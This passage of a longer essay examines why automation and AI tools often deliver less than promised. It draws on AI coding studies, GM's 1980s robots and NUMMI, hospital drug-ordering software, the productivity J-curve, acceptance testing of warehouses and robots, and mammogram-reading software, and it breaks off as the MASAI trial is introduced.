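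The number of releases is an imperfect measure of what users get. A team that publishes a new version on the first of every month will show no increase in releases, even if each version contains twice as many improvements. The 30% figure could therefore understate the benefit.

App store data offer a check on whether speeding up one step improves the result. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%.

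Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps didn't suit people's needs any better, because a growing share of apps were little used. This seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still have grown by a third. They also acknowledge that good new apps may go unnoticed because people have limited attention. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

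### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

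The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. By this method, AI made developers about 1.46 times as productive. The rest of the increase occurred among users and non-users alike, possibly because of AI tools that affected everyone, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.1 times.

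The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a common sign that the earlier change was bad, didn't rise. This measure misses faults that nobody reverses and code that later proves hard to maintain.

Review became the bottleneck as the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

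Reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21/39). If the company had required comments on the same share as in early 2025, and reviewers had commented on no more than they did, review would have limited volume to about 1.7 times its earlier level, instead of 3.1. The study doesn't measure how many faults the comments used to catch, so we can't tell whether commenting on a smaller share was sensible.

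The gain also came with higher costs. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on it. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code projects but by only 12% in those from before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

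The two studies' findings conflict less than they appear to. He and colleagues counted pull requests, which are in the middle of the chain, and Demirer and colleagues also found large increases there. The 30% figure is for releases, which He and colleagues didn't count. A company could double its pull requests without reversing a larger share of them and still give its customers only a few more features. The samples also differ, since one study covers public projects on GitHub and the other covers a single company's private code.

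### Which result to put in the claim

Kroger needed a claim about the total cost per delivered order, including Ocado's fees, the building and the van, at a stated number of orders a week. A claim about picks per hour could have been true at all eight warehouses even if none of them was profitable. Asking for the cost per order at half the expected volume would have shown how much the plan depended on demand.

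Ocado could reasonably have refused to guarantee that cost, because it doesn't control how many people in Florida order groceries. A fee for each delivered order would have been a compromise. Ocado would probably have charged more per order or declined to build where demand looked doubtful, and either way Kroger would have had a warning before it spent the money. Kroger paid for capacity instead, which left it with most of the risk, and it had to pay $350 million to get out.

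A company that buys a coding agent should measure how long a customer's request takes to become a working feature that people use. It should also record serious faults and total staff hours, including review. The software company's target covered none of these, so the company could meet it while reviewers commented on a much smaller share of the code.

The speed of the automated step is still worth recording because it helps locate the delay. If code arrives twice as fast but features don't, the agent has sped up coding and the delay is somewhere else. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer advises companies to look for where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there. In Amdahl's terms, a company should find the step that takes the largest share of the total time (p) before paying for a greater speedup (s).

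## What has to change around the machine, and how long it takes

Even a company that automates the right step may gain little until it changes the work around the machine. A welding robot needs a car body with joints that its arm can reach and technicians who can fix it quickly, so somebody has to redesign the car and retrain the staff. Economists call two investments complements when each is worth more if the company also makes the other. Here is an invented example, with a factory's output per hour of labour starting at 100:

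| | Old jobs, training and design | New jobs, training and design |
|---|---|---|
| Without robots | 100 | 115 |
| With robots | 95 | 140 |

The same robots lower output by five points under the old arrangements and raise it by 25 under the new ones. A manager who tried only the robots would conclude that they don't work. A vendor who demonstrated the finished factory could credit the robots with all 40 points, although the new arrangements alone would have added 15.

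### What General Motors spent

General Motors (GM) bought robots in the 1980s to counter Japanese carmakers, which were selling Americans cheaper and more reliable cars. Roger Smith, who became GM's chairman in 1981, believed that the robots would cut labour costs enough to stop them.

The $45 billion and $90 billion often given as the cost of GM's automation both cover much broader spending. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* quotes GM's finance chief, who said in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion on "the automotive business" since 1980. The $90 billion figure, from Taylor's *Can GM Remodel Itself?* (1992), covers the whole decade and includes the purchase of other companies. Taylor also writes that GM put $77 billion into new plants and equipment to reduce labour costs.

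Jensen's *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and Control Systems* lists GM's capital spending year by year, and the total for 1980–89 is $77.4 billion. Taylor's $77 billion therefore seems to be everything GM spent on buildings, tools and machinery. The Tuck case study puts GM's spending on "new technology and automation" from 1983 to 1985 at $25 billion, but Jensen's figure for all capital spending in those years is only $19.2 billion. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the robots alone. GM's total capital spending for the decade was more than three times the combined stock-market value of Toyota and Honda in 1985, which was $21.5 billion.

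### Robots at Hamtramck

GM's showpiece was a luxury-car plant on the border of Detroit and Hamtramck. When it opened in 1985, GM planned for 260 robots and 4,500 workers to build 60 cars an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985). The analyst Maryann Keller described the early months in her book *Rude Awakening*, which IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* summarises. Painting robots sprayed each other, the line stopped for hours while technicians looked for software faults, and computers sent instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars.

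In November 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that Hamtramck and another new GM plant employed more people and were less productive than many older factories run by GM's American rivals. Smith conceded that "the software has been a problem". GM also dropped a plan to build its next family cars without a fixed assembly line. Computer-guided carriers would have moved each car between independent work stations, so one faulty car would not hold up the rest. The software and carriers weren't ready, and managers went back to the most recent method that had worked.

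Robots that break down often can increase the number of people a plant needs. Robert Lutz, a senior executive at several American carmakers, told the Tuck researchers that companies had replaced assembly workers with technicians who cost more. Taylor blames GM for training its workers poorly and for failing, unlike Honda, to design cars that robots could easily assemble.

Hamtramck did recover. Its manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that removing unproven and misapplied technology had helped, but he gave more credit to involving the workers. Assemblers who saw early versions of two new Cadillacs prompted almost 300 changes to the designs. Engineers cut the fasteners in one car's bumpers from 217 to 34. Between 1986 and 1991, productivity rose 65% and defects per car fell 73%.

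Those gains started from a terrible first year, and they didn't make the plant a good investment. Taylor reports that the plant had run at little more than half its capacity since it opened, which made it "perpetually uneconomic". Both accounts can be right, because a plant can use fewer hours per car and still build too few cars to pay for itself.

GM continued to automate, and by 2001 the plant had more than 1,100 robots. Automotive Design & Production's *GM Detroit Hamtramck Slow Start but Gaining Speed* reports that the time to build a car fell from 43.1 hours in 1999 to 30.4 in the first nine months of 2001, after GM reorganised the work. Some of that fall may have been recovery from launching a new model in 1999. Still, the plant was far more productive with four times as many robots as in 1985, so the number of robots had not been the original problem.

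### The same workers under Toyota's management

GM's best results in the 1980s came from a plant with less automation. In 1984 GM and Toyota opened a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), in a California factory that GM had closed two years earlier. Toyota designed the cars and ran the plant. Adler (1992) reports in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* that 85% of the workers had worked at the factory under GM. Absenteeism was about 25% then, and the factory was among GM's least productive. At NUMMI absenteeism averaged 2.5%, and within two years the plant was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States.

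In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos compared three car plants, adjusting for differences between the cars. GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 hours of labour per car, while NUMMI needed 19 and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan needed 16. NUMMI closed four-fifths of the gap between an ordinary GM plant and one of Toyota's.

Each job had a standard procedure that workers followed to the second, and Adler found that workers generally agreed they worked harder than they had for GM. But teams of workers wrote and revised those procedures themselves, whereas the old plant had employed 82 engineers to set them. Workers could also pull a cord to summon help and, if necessary, stop the line.

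NUMMI shows that an American plant could nearly match Toyota without the advanced robots GM was buying elsewhere. But too many things changed there at once to tell which mattered most. Toyota's car may have been easier to build, and workers who had lost their jobs when the old plant closed had good reason to cooperate.

### Why GM didn't copy its own best plant

High labour costs under union contracts don't adequately explain GM's decline, though they are the most popular explanation. GM did pay more than its Japanese rivals, but direct labour was only about 10% of its total costs, while parts from suppliers were about 70%. Robots that replaced half of the direct labour would have cut total costs by 5% at most, before counting the price of the robots. The workforce can't explain the poor productivity either, since NUMMI hired largely the same people and kept their union.

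Managers' ignorance explains the early 1980s better than it explains later years. Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026) describes a confidential 35-page document from January 1987 in which GM's own study team explained NUMMI's success. GM still took more than two decades to adopt Toyota's methods consistently.

Those methods were hard to adopt partly because they depend on trust. Stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute, so managers had to believe that workers would pull the cord only for real problems, and workers had to believe that nobody would punish them for pulling it. No contract can list every situation that justifies stopping the line. Steven Bera, a GM executive who had worked at NUMMI, told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that some GM plants installed the cord and then shouted at workers who pulled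 it.

GM's past behaviour made its promises hard to believe. In 1984 it proposed teamwork and joint problem-solving to the union, but a leaked memo then suggested that it planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. At a parts plant in New Jersey, managers asked for suggestions and received many, but had assigned nobody to reply, and the workers soon stopped making them.

This account rests heavily on interviews and hindsight, and nobody has measured how much of the productivity gap came from mistrust. Poor car design and weak cooperation with suppliers mattered too. But mistrust, unlike the other explanations, explains why GM made such slow progress even though it knew what to copy and had the money to do it.

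### Comparisons across many factories

Other American companies besides GM also got little from good machines. Jaikumar's 1986 study found that flexible manufacturing systems in the United States made far fewer kinds of part than those in Japan and were used less. American systems cut metal for 52% of the available time and Japanese ones for 84%. The Japanese systems were also available for more hours, so they cut metal for 20.2 hours a day, compared with 8.3 for the American ones.

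The Japanese and American companies had similar machines but staffed them differently. Engineers made up more than 40% of the workforce at the Japanese companies and 8% at the American ones. All the Japanese workers had training on computer-controlled machine tools, compared with fewer than a quarter of the Americans. The Japanese companies introduced an average of 22 new parts a year on each system, and the Americans introduced one. Different customers could explain some of this, since a company with steady orders for ten parts has no reason to make 93, but they can't easily explain why expensive American machines stood idle for almost half the available time.

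The largest comparison of car plants grew out of a project John Krafcik began in 1986 as a student at MIT, comparing four plants, including NUMMI and the GM factory it replaced (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012). By 1990 he and John Paul MacDuffie had data from 70 plants. They analysed 62 of them in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) and found that "lean" plants, which followed methods like Toyota's, had much better productivity and quality than traditional mass producers.

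A lean plant keeps few parts in reserve between stations, so a fault soon stops the line and somebody has to find its cause. This works only if workers have the skill and motivation to solve problems. MacDuffie and Krafcik argue that the same skills make automation more valuable. In a traditional plant, a vendor or specialist gets a new machine working and then leaves, taking much of the knowledge with them. In a lean plant, the workers often get the machine working themselves and keep improving it, which Japanese plants called "giving wisdom to the machine".

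Womack, Jones and Roos used data from the same project to compare plants' automation with their efficiency. The most automated plant, in Europe, had automated 48% of its assembly steps but needed 70% more labour per car than the most efficient plant, in Japan, which had automated 34%. They attributed about a third of the differences in productivity across the sample to automation. So automation helped on average, but much less than GM had expected.

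None of these researchers assigned robots or work methods at random. A well-run company may both choose better robots and train its workers better, which would make robots and work methods look more complementary than they are. The evidence is strongest against the simpler belief that a plant's productivity depends mainly on how many machines it has.

### The savings from electronic health records

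Hospitals also bought technology before changing how they worked. In 2005 Richard Hillestad and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, estimated that electronic health records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year, about 4% of its health spending. General Electric and Cerner, which sold electronic record systems, helped pay for the study.

The figure was RAND's estimate of potential savings. RAND assumed that 90% of hospitals and doctors would adopt the records over 15 years, that the systems could exchange information and that staff would use them effectively. The Congressional Budget Office objected in 2008 that RAND had relied on studies with favourable results and left out those that found no benefit.

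In 2013 Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones, also at RAND, wrote that annual health spending had since risen from about $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and couldn't exchange data, and hospitals' failure to redesign care around the records.

This diagnosis is plausible, but the rise in spending is weak evidence for it. A 4% saving would be hard to detect within a 40% increase, and only eight of the 15 years had passed. Kellermann and Jones were also explaining why their own institute's forecast had not come true. They blamed hospitals for not meeting its conditions, which leaves the original estimate intact, but that estimate may have been too high.

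### Two children's hospitals

Drug-ordering software provides a more direct comparison, because researchers counted deaths. In October 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to computerised ordering across the whole hospital in six days. Yong Han and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children who had been transferred there from other hospitals. Before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.6%), compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate.

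Han's team described several ways the new arrangements delayed treatment. Staff used to order drugs while a critically ill child was still on the way, but the software didn't accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. An order that took a few seconds on paper now took one or two minutes. The hospital had also moved drugs from the intensive care unit to a central pharmacy. The software was slow and carried risks like those Koppel and colleagues found, but some of the delay came from decisions about registration and storage.

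Christopher Longhurst and colleagues (2010) reported the opposite result at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California. The hospital introduced a commercial system in November 2007 after adapting it to local needs. Deaths fell from 1.01 to 0.72 per 100 discharges. After adjustment, the reduction was 20%, with a confidence interval from 0.8% to 40%. The researchers estimated that 36 fewer children had died over 18 months.

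The Californian hospital had five more years to learn from others' mistakes, including Pittsburgh's. A third hospital, Seattle Children's, used the same company's software as Pittsburgh but prepared sets of standard orders for intensive care in advance, so that doctors did not have to enter each order separately. Mark Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) found that mortality in its intensive care unit went from 4.2% to 3.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three results suggest that how a hospital introduced the software mattered more than the decision to computerise.

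They can't prove it, because before-and-after studies also pick up everything else that changed. The five-month period in Pittsburgh ran through autumn and winter, while the comparison period covered a full year, and the patients may have been sicker in ways the researchers' adjustment missed. The Californian hospital had introduced an emergency response team in 2005, which another study credited with an 18% fall in deaths. Longhurst's comparison period began in 2001, so some of that earlier improvement could be mistaken for an effect of the software.

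The length of the studies also matters, because five months might capture only the disruption, while 18 months gives staff time to adapt. A hospital could reduce these problems by introducing the software to its wards in random order and comparing the wards that have it with those still waiting. It could also stop the rollout if deaths began to rise.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) gives a general explanation for such delays. When a firm adopts a major new technology, it spends time on training, new procedures and redesigned products. These are investments, but accountants and national statisticians mostly don't count them as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, forming a J on a graph.

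For example, a factory with 100 workers makes $20 million of goods a year. It assigns ten workers to redesign the work for two years, and output falls to $18 million a year. In the third year they return to production, and the new methods raise output to $23 million a year. Measured output per worker falls 10%, then rises to 15% above its starting level. The factory loses $4 million of output over the two years and recovers it after 16 months of higher output.

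In the first part of the J, measured productivity understates the firm's actual productivity because it leaves out the value of the new methods. In the later part, it overstates productivity because it counts the extra goods but not the earlier work that made them possible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the unrecorded investments that accompanied computers and software would raise the measured level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. That estimate depends on inferring the size of those investments from stock-market values.

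Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Most of the AI was used in production, such as software that inspects parts through a camera, and the data predate today's agents.

Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. Productivity fell by 1.33 percentage points in a simple comparison, and by about 60 points after a correction for differences between firms that choose AI and firms that don't. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Few factories would survive a 60-point drop, so it is hard to believe that a typical factory had one. Corrections of this kind also often give imprecise results, and may apply only to firms for which adopting was a close decision.

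Older businesses had the largest losses, and about a third of those losses came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. This suggests that AI disrupted routines the factories still needed. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later, which fits the rising part of the J-curve.

But that result covers only firms that survived. If 30 of 100 adopters close and the other 70 grow by 20%, the survivors look successful even though the group's total output has fallen by 16%. Early adopters may also have already been better managed. The study therefore gives stronger evidence of an initial loss than of a later gain that offsets it.

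### How to tell a delayed gain from none

Vendors can use the J-curve to excuse almost any failure. If a product disappoints after two years, they can say the gain is still to come, and after five years they can blame the customer for reorganising badly. Neither claim can be tested unless someone said beforehand how long the dip would last and what the customer had to change.

A real J-curve should produce evidence before the gain arrives. The firm should be able to show the hours it spent on training and redesign, and early signs that they are working, such as fewer breakdowns each month or less time spent on exceptions. Sites that made these changes should start to outperform sites that bought the same machine and didn't. If breakdowns stay level for a year and the sites that made the changes do no better, the most likely explanation is that no gain is coming.

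The firm also needs to know what the reorganisation would have achieved without the machine. Hamtramck's 65% improvement is poor evidence that GM's original purchase was worthwhile, because it came after GM removed some of the technology and changed how people worked.

A machine that eventually does everything its seller promised can still lose the buyer money if the savings start too late. For example, a $10 million system might last eight years and save $2.5 million a year. At a 10% annual cost of capital, those savings are worth $13.3 million today. If they don't begin until the fourth year, they are worth $7.1 million, which is less than the system cost.

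### When the model changes faster than the firm

An AI agent needs no new building, so its dip could be shorter than a factory's. Better models may also need less preparation. If an agent can find the right document among hundreds, the company doesn't have to sort its files first. Agents can also do some of the reorganising themselves, for example by writing missing instructions or tests.

Other changes take as long as they ever did. An organization still has to decide who is responsible for a new model's mistakes and persuade staff that their suggestions won't cost them their jobs. Existing systems also seem to slow the benefits. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI seemed to help much less in older code projects than in newer ones. That resembles McElheran's finding about older factories, but old code and old factories may be difficult for different reasons.

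Frequent new models also make the J-curve harder to test. If a company replaces its agent every six months and its output rises after two years, the cause could be the fourth model or the two years of staff training. The company could find out by giving the new model to a team that still works in the old way. If that team improves just as much, the company could have skipped the reorganisation and waited for the newer model.

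Some preparation loses its value when the model changes. Staff may spend weeks learning to phrase requests to avoid a mistake that the agent's next version may not make. Clear rules about who can approve a refund, or reliable records of what each product costs, are useful with any model and would help human staff even if the agent never proved useful. A company that expects to replace its agent soon should spend more on this kind of preparation.

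## How buyers and hospitals test automation before relying on it

Buyers can find many of these shortfalls before they rely on a machine. Factories and warehouses use acceptance tests, which are agreed trials that a machine must pass before the buyer takes it over or pays in full. Hospitals can run new software in the background, test it on invented patient cases or, more rarely, evaluate it in a randomised trial.

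### At the maker's factory and on the buyer's site

The first acceptance test often takes place at the maker's factory. It catches missing functions, faulty software and badly made parts while the engineers who built the machine are there to fix them. It can't show how well the machine will work with the buyer's uneven floor, computer network or sagging pallets, so the buyer needs to test it again on site.

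FEM's *Standards of the acceptance and availability of installations with storage/retrieval machines* (1989) describes acceptance tests for automated warehouses, where cranes run along the aisles to store and fetch goods. FEM is a European federation of companies that make this equipment. The function test checks that the installation does what the contract lists, without considering speed or breakdowns. The performance test measures speed, but only if the contract gives a measurable figure. The availability test measures how much of an agreed period the installation is able to work.

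The order of the tests matters because the warranty starts and the risk passes to the buyer when the buyer accepts the installation. FEM doesn't require the seller to demonstrate full performance by then. A buyer that accepts after the function test may therefore get a warehouse that performs every function in the contract, but at half the promised speed. The two sides can agree to run the performance test before acceptance, and the buyer should usually insist on it. A company that starts using the warehouse before accepting it takes on the risk from that day.

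Robot arms have their own standard, which covers much less of the job. ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots performance criteria and related test methods* (1998), usually called ISO 9283, describes how to measure an arm's precision, speed and stiffness. For example, it separates accuracy (how close the arm gets to the position it was told to reach) from repeatability (how closely it returns to the same position). An arm can return to within 0.02 mm of the same point every time, even if that point is 1 mm from where it should be.

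None of these measurements shows whether the arm can pick up a greasy bracket, so the buyer still needs a trial with its own parts. ISO also does not specify which characteristics to test for a particular robot, though an annex gives guidance for typical uses.

### What counts as downtime

Two people can calculate different results from the same availability test if they weight downtime differently. FEM gives the example of a warehouse with three cranes, observed for 32 hours. Losing one crane removes a third of the capacity, so its downtime counts for a third, while downtime of the fixed equipment at the front counts in full because nothing can move without it.

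| Part | Hours down | Hours caused by the customer | Weight | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Crane 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Crane 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| Front equipment | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |

The total is 0.8 hours, which gives an availability of 97.5%. Including the downtime that the customer caused would lower it to 96.5%. In another of FEM's examples, the parts of a larger warehouse are down for a combined 129 minutes in an eight-hour day. Weighting reduces this to 38 minutes, which gives an availability of 92.1%.

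FEM's list of problems outside the seller's control includes dust, unstable loads, loose film and operating errors, which are all common in warehouses. It seems fair not to blame a seller for its customer's mistakes, but a machine could pass its test and still stop several times a day because of these problems. The buyer should therefore ask for both figures, the one that excludes these stops to judge the seller and the one that includes them to plan its own work.

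If a crane misses a position and corrects itself without help, FEM doesn't count the fault as lost availability. A crane that needed two attempts at every shelf could therefore score 100% for availability, and only a performance test would reveal how slow it was.

German engineers have published similar rules. VDI's *Availability of transport and storage systems including subsystems and elements* (2004) calls for estimating availability during planning and measuring it when the system starts up. VDI (2012) offers an alternative, performance availability, which involves recording waiting times, and applies it to a warehouse and an airport baggage system. Waiting times are closer to what the buyer cares about, because bags can arrive late even when every conveyor is running.

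### How long a test has to be

A short test can't establish that failures are rare. Suppose a machine has the same chance p of failing on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of getting through n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

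100 test runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000. If one run fails, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 470 runs in total, and if two fail, it takes about 630.

A buyer that demands 300 clean runs will also turn away some good machines:

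| True failure rate | Chance of 300 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A machine that fails once in 1,000 attempts fails a tenth as often as the buyer allows, yet it has a one-in-four chance of failing the test. A longer test that allowed a few failures would separate good machines from bad ones more reliably.

The runs also have to resemble the work. Picking up the same box 300 times shows little about how a robot will handle other boxes, and a test on a quiet morning may miss a fault that appears only when the controls get hot. For slow tasks, it is hard to complete enough runs to satisfy the rule. A robot that makes a pick every minute could finish 300 in five hours, but software that closes a company's accounts once a month would need 25 years.

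Measuring availability takes even longer, because the result is imprecise until the tester has seen many breakdowns. FEM shows how widely measurements of a machine with a true availability of 90% can vary after only a few breakdowns, and recommends agreeing the observation time in the contract. If the time between breakdowns and the repair time both vary randomly, following exponential distributions, a test of that machine with ten breakdowns will usually give a result between 79% and 96%. With 100 breakdowns, the range narrows to between 87% and 92%. A machine that is available 99% of the time and takes an hour to repair breaks down about once every 100 hours, so seeing even ten breakdowns takes six weeks of running day and night.

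Repeating a failed test also makes a substandard machine more likely to pass by luck. FEM gives the seller time to make improvements and then further chances to pass, which is reasonable for a new installation whose faults are still coming to light. But if a substandard machine has a 20% chance of passing each test, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three, even if nobody improves it. The buyer can guard against this by making each repeat longer than the last or by counting all the results together.

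### Payment tied to results

A contract can let the buyer hold back part of the price until the machine passes its tests. This gives the seller a reason to finish the job, but it also encourages both sides to argue over which stoppages count against the machine. If the buyer of a $10 million warehouse holds back 20%, $2 million could depend on whether loose film or the machine itself caused a stoppage.

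Random variation matters more when money depends on the test result. A machine whose true availability is exactly the agreed 95% will fail about half of its tests. A careful seller will therefore promise less than it expects to deliver, charge for the risk or ask for an easier test. Buyers may learn more from the figure promised in a contract with penalties than from the one in a brochure, even if the contract figure is lower.

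Holding back money protects the buyer only until the last test. A fee for each completed unit of work, like Lumper's fee per pick, continues for as long as the robots work, so it also protects the buyer if its products change. It doesn't compensate the buyer for late orders when the robots stop, so the buyer may need a separate penalty.

### Running hospital software silently

In silent mode, a hospital runs software on live cases but hides the output from staff, so it doesn't affect anyone's treatment. Mass General Brigham did this with its sepsis alarm. This lets a hospital check whether the software receives the data it needs, how often it would raise an alarm and how its predictions compare with what happened to the patients.

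*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes such a test of Google's software for reading mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. On 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services, the software caught 54.1% of cancers, while the first human reader caught 43.7%. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. Despite the good result on stored images, the live data differed enough that the software needed a new threshold for deciding which images were suspicious.

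This silent run was too small to show how well the software detected cancer at each site. Human readers had found 7.5 cancers per 1,000 women in the stored images. At that rate, 9,266 cases would contain about 70 cancers, or six per site. A hospital can notice within weeks that software is flagging twice as many patients as expected, but may need years to learn whether it is missing more cancers.

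In local validation, a hospital compares the software's predictions with its own patients' outcomes. This can be faster with stored records than with a silent run, in which the software makes predictions from live data but staff don't see them. But stored records may contain corrections and late results that the software wouldn't have had at the time. It makes sense to use both, with stored records to check predictions of rare outcomes and a silent run to check how the software handles live data.

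Neither method shows what staff will do with the output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a large language model. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is long out of date and the trial did not involve real patients, but the model's own score was a poor guide to how much it would help a doctor.

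### Giving a hospital's computer dangerous orders

The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that surveys hospitals about safety, tests drug-ordering software after hospitals install it. Hospital staff enter invented patients into the live system, and a clinician orders drugs that could harm them. Almost all of these orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020, *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*). The score is the share of the orders that the software blocks or warns about.

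The test is designed to make cheating difficult. It includes harmless orders, so a hospital can't pass by warning about everything. Staff have six hours to finish, and each hospital gets a slightly different set of questions. Leapfrog disqualifies fewer than 1% of hospitals a year for taking too long or reporting too many warnings on harmless orders.

Classen and colleagues analysed results from 2,314 hospitals over ten years:

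| Average share of dangerous orders caught | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and single doses | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as age and laboratory results | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drugs that are unsafe with the patient's illness | 20.4% | 33.2% |

After ten years, the typical system still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. The trend is less certain than that figure, because the number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018, and the later group may have differed from the first. Hospitals also chose whether to take part, so those that didn't may have had worse systems.

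Scores have continued to rise. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) puts recent scores at about 75% and reports that almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. Leapfrog changed the test's content and scoring starting in 2020, which may explain part of the increase.

Co and colleagues also measured how much of the shortfall arose during installation. They tested Medi-Span, a database that many hospitals use to generate drug warnings, with every warning switched on. It scored 94%. Hospitals that had installed the same product averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24% to 100%. The product caught every order that could kill a patient, while the hospitals caught an average of 81.2% of them. The brand of record system explained almost none of the variation between hospitals, so most of it probably came from how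 each hospital had set up its warnings.

Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and the result makes the product look better than its customers. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to hospitals. They switch warnings off with good reason, because doctors who see too many stop reading them, and the test didn't penalize the product for excessive warnings. Still, a hospital would have learned almost nothing from a product demonstration about whether its own system would catch a fatal order.

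The Leapfrog test stops when the warning appears, so it doesn't show whether a busy doctor would heed it. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each five-point increase in score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. The difference is surprisingly large, and hospitals that set up their warnings carefully probably prevent injuries in other ways too. But few tests of automation have any evidence linking their scores to actual harm, and this one takes most hospitals only two or three hours.

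### Mammogram software that didn't help

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 after promising studies on selected sets of images. American clinics rarely used it until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay more for mammograms read with it. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

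Seven clinics that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002 found hardly any more cancers with it. The share of women without cancer who got a false alarm rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and biopsies rose by a fifth.

Later results were a fairer test because early users might have needed practice. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection software to 129,807 they read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

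Lehman and colleagues explain that the early studies misled people by measuring whether the software could mark cancers on selected images, when most women who come for screening don't have cancer. Even on the most optimistic estimate, the software would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to dismiss every false mark and still take the useful one seriously.

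The American comparisons were not randomised, so differences between clinics may have hidden a small benefit. An English randomised trial had a better result. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers without it found 199. Recalls for further tests rose from 3.4% to 3.9%. England normally used two readers, so the software could have saved labour there by replacing one of them, whereas American clinics typically had one reader and added the cost of the software.

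In a commentary adapted by MDedge in 2015, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis argued that society should withhold broad spending on new medical technologies until large studies prove that they work in practice. Even a $40 million trial would have cost no more than the United States spent on computer-aided detection in five weeks.

### The MASAI trial

Newer software for reading mammograms, which learns from large numbers of images, has had a much stronger test. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

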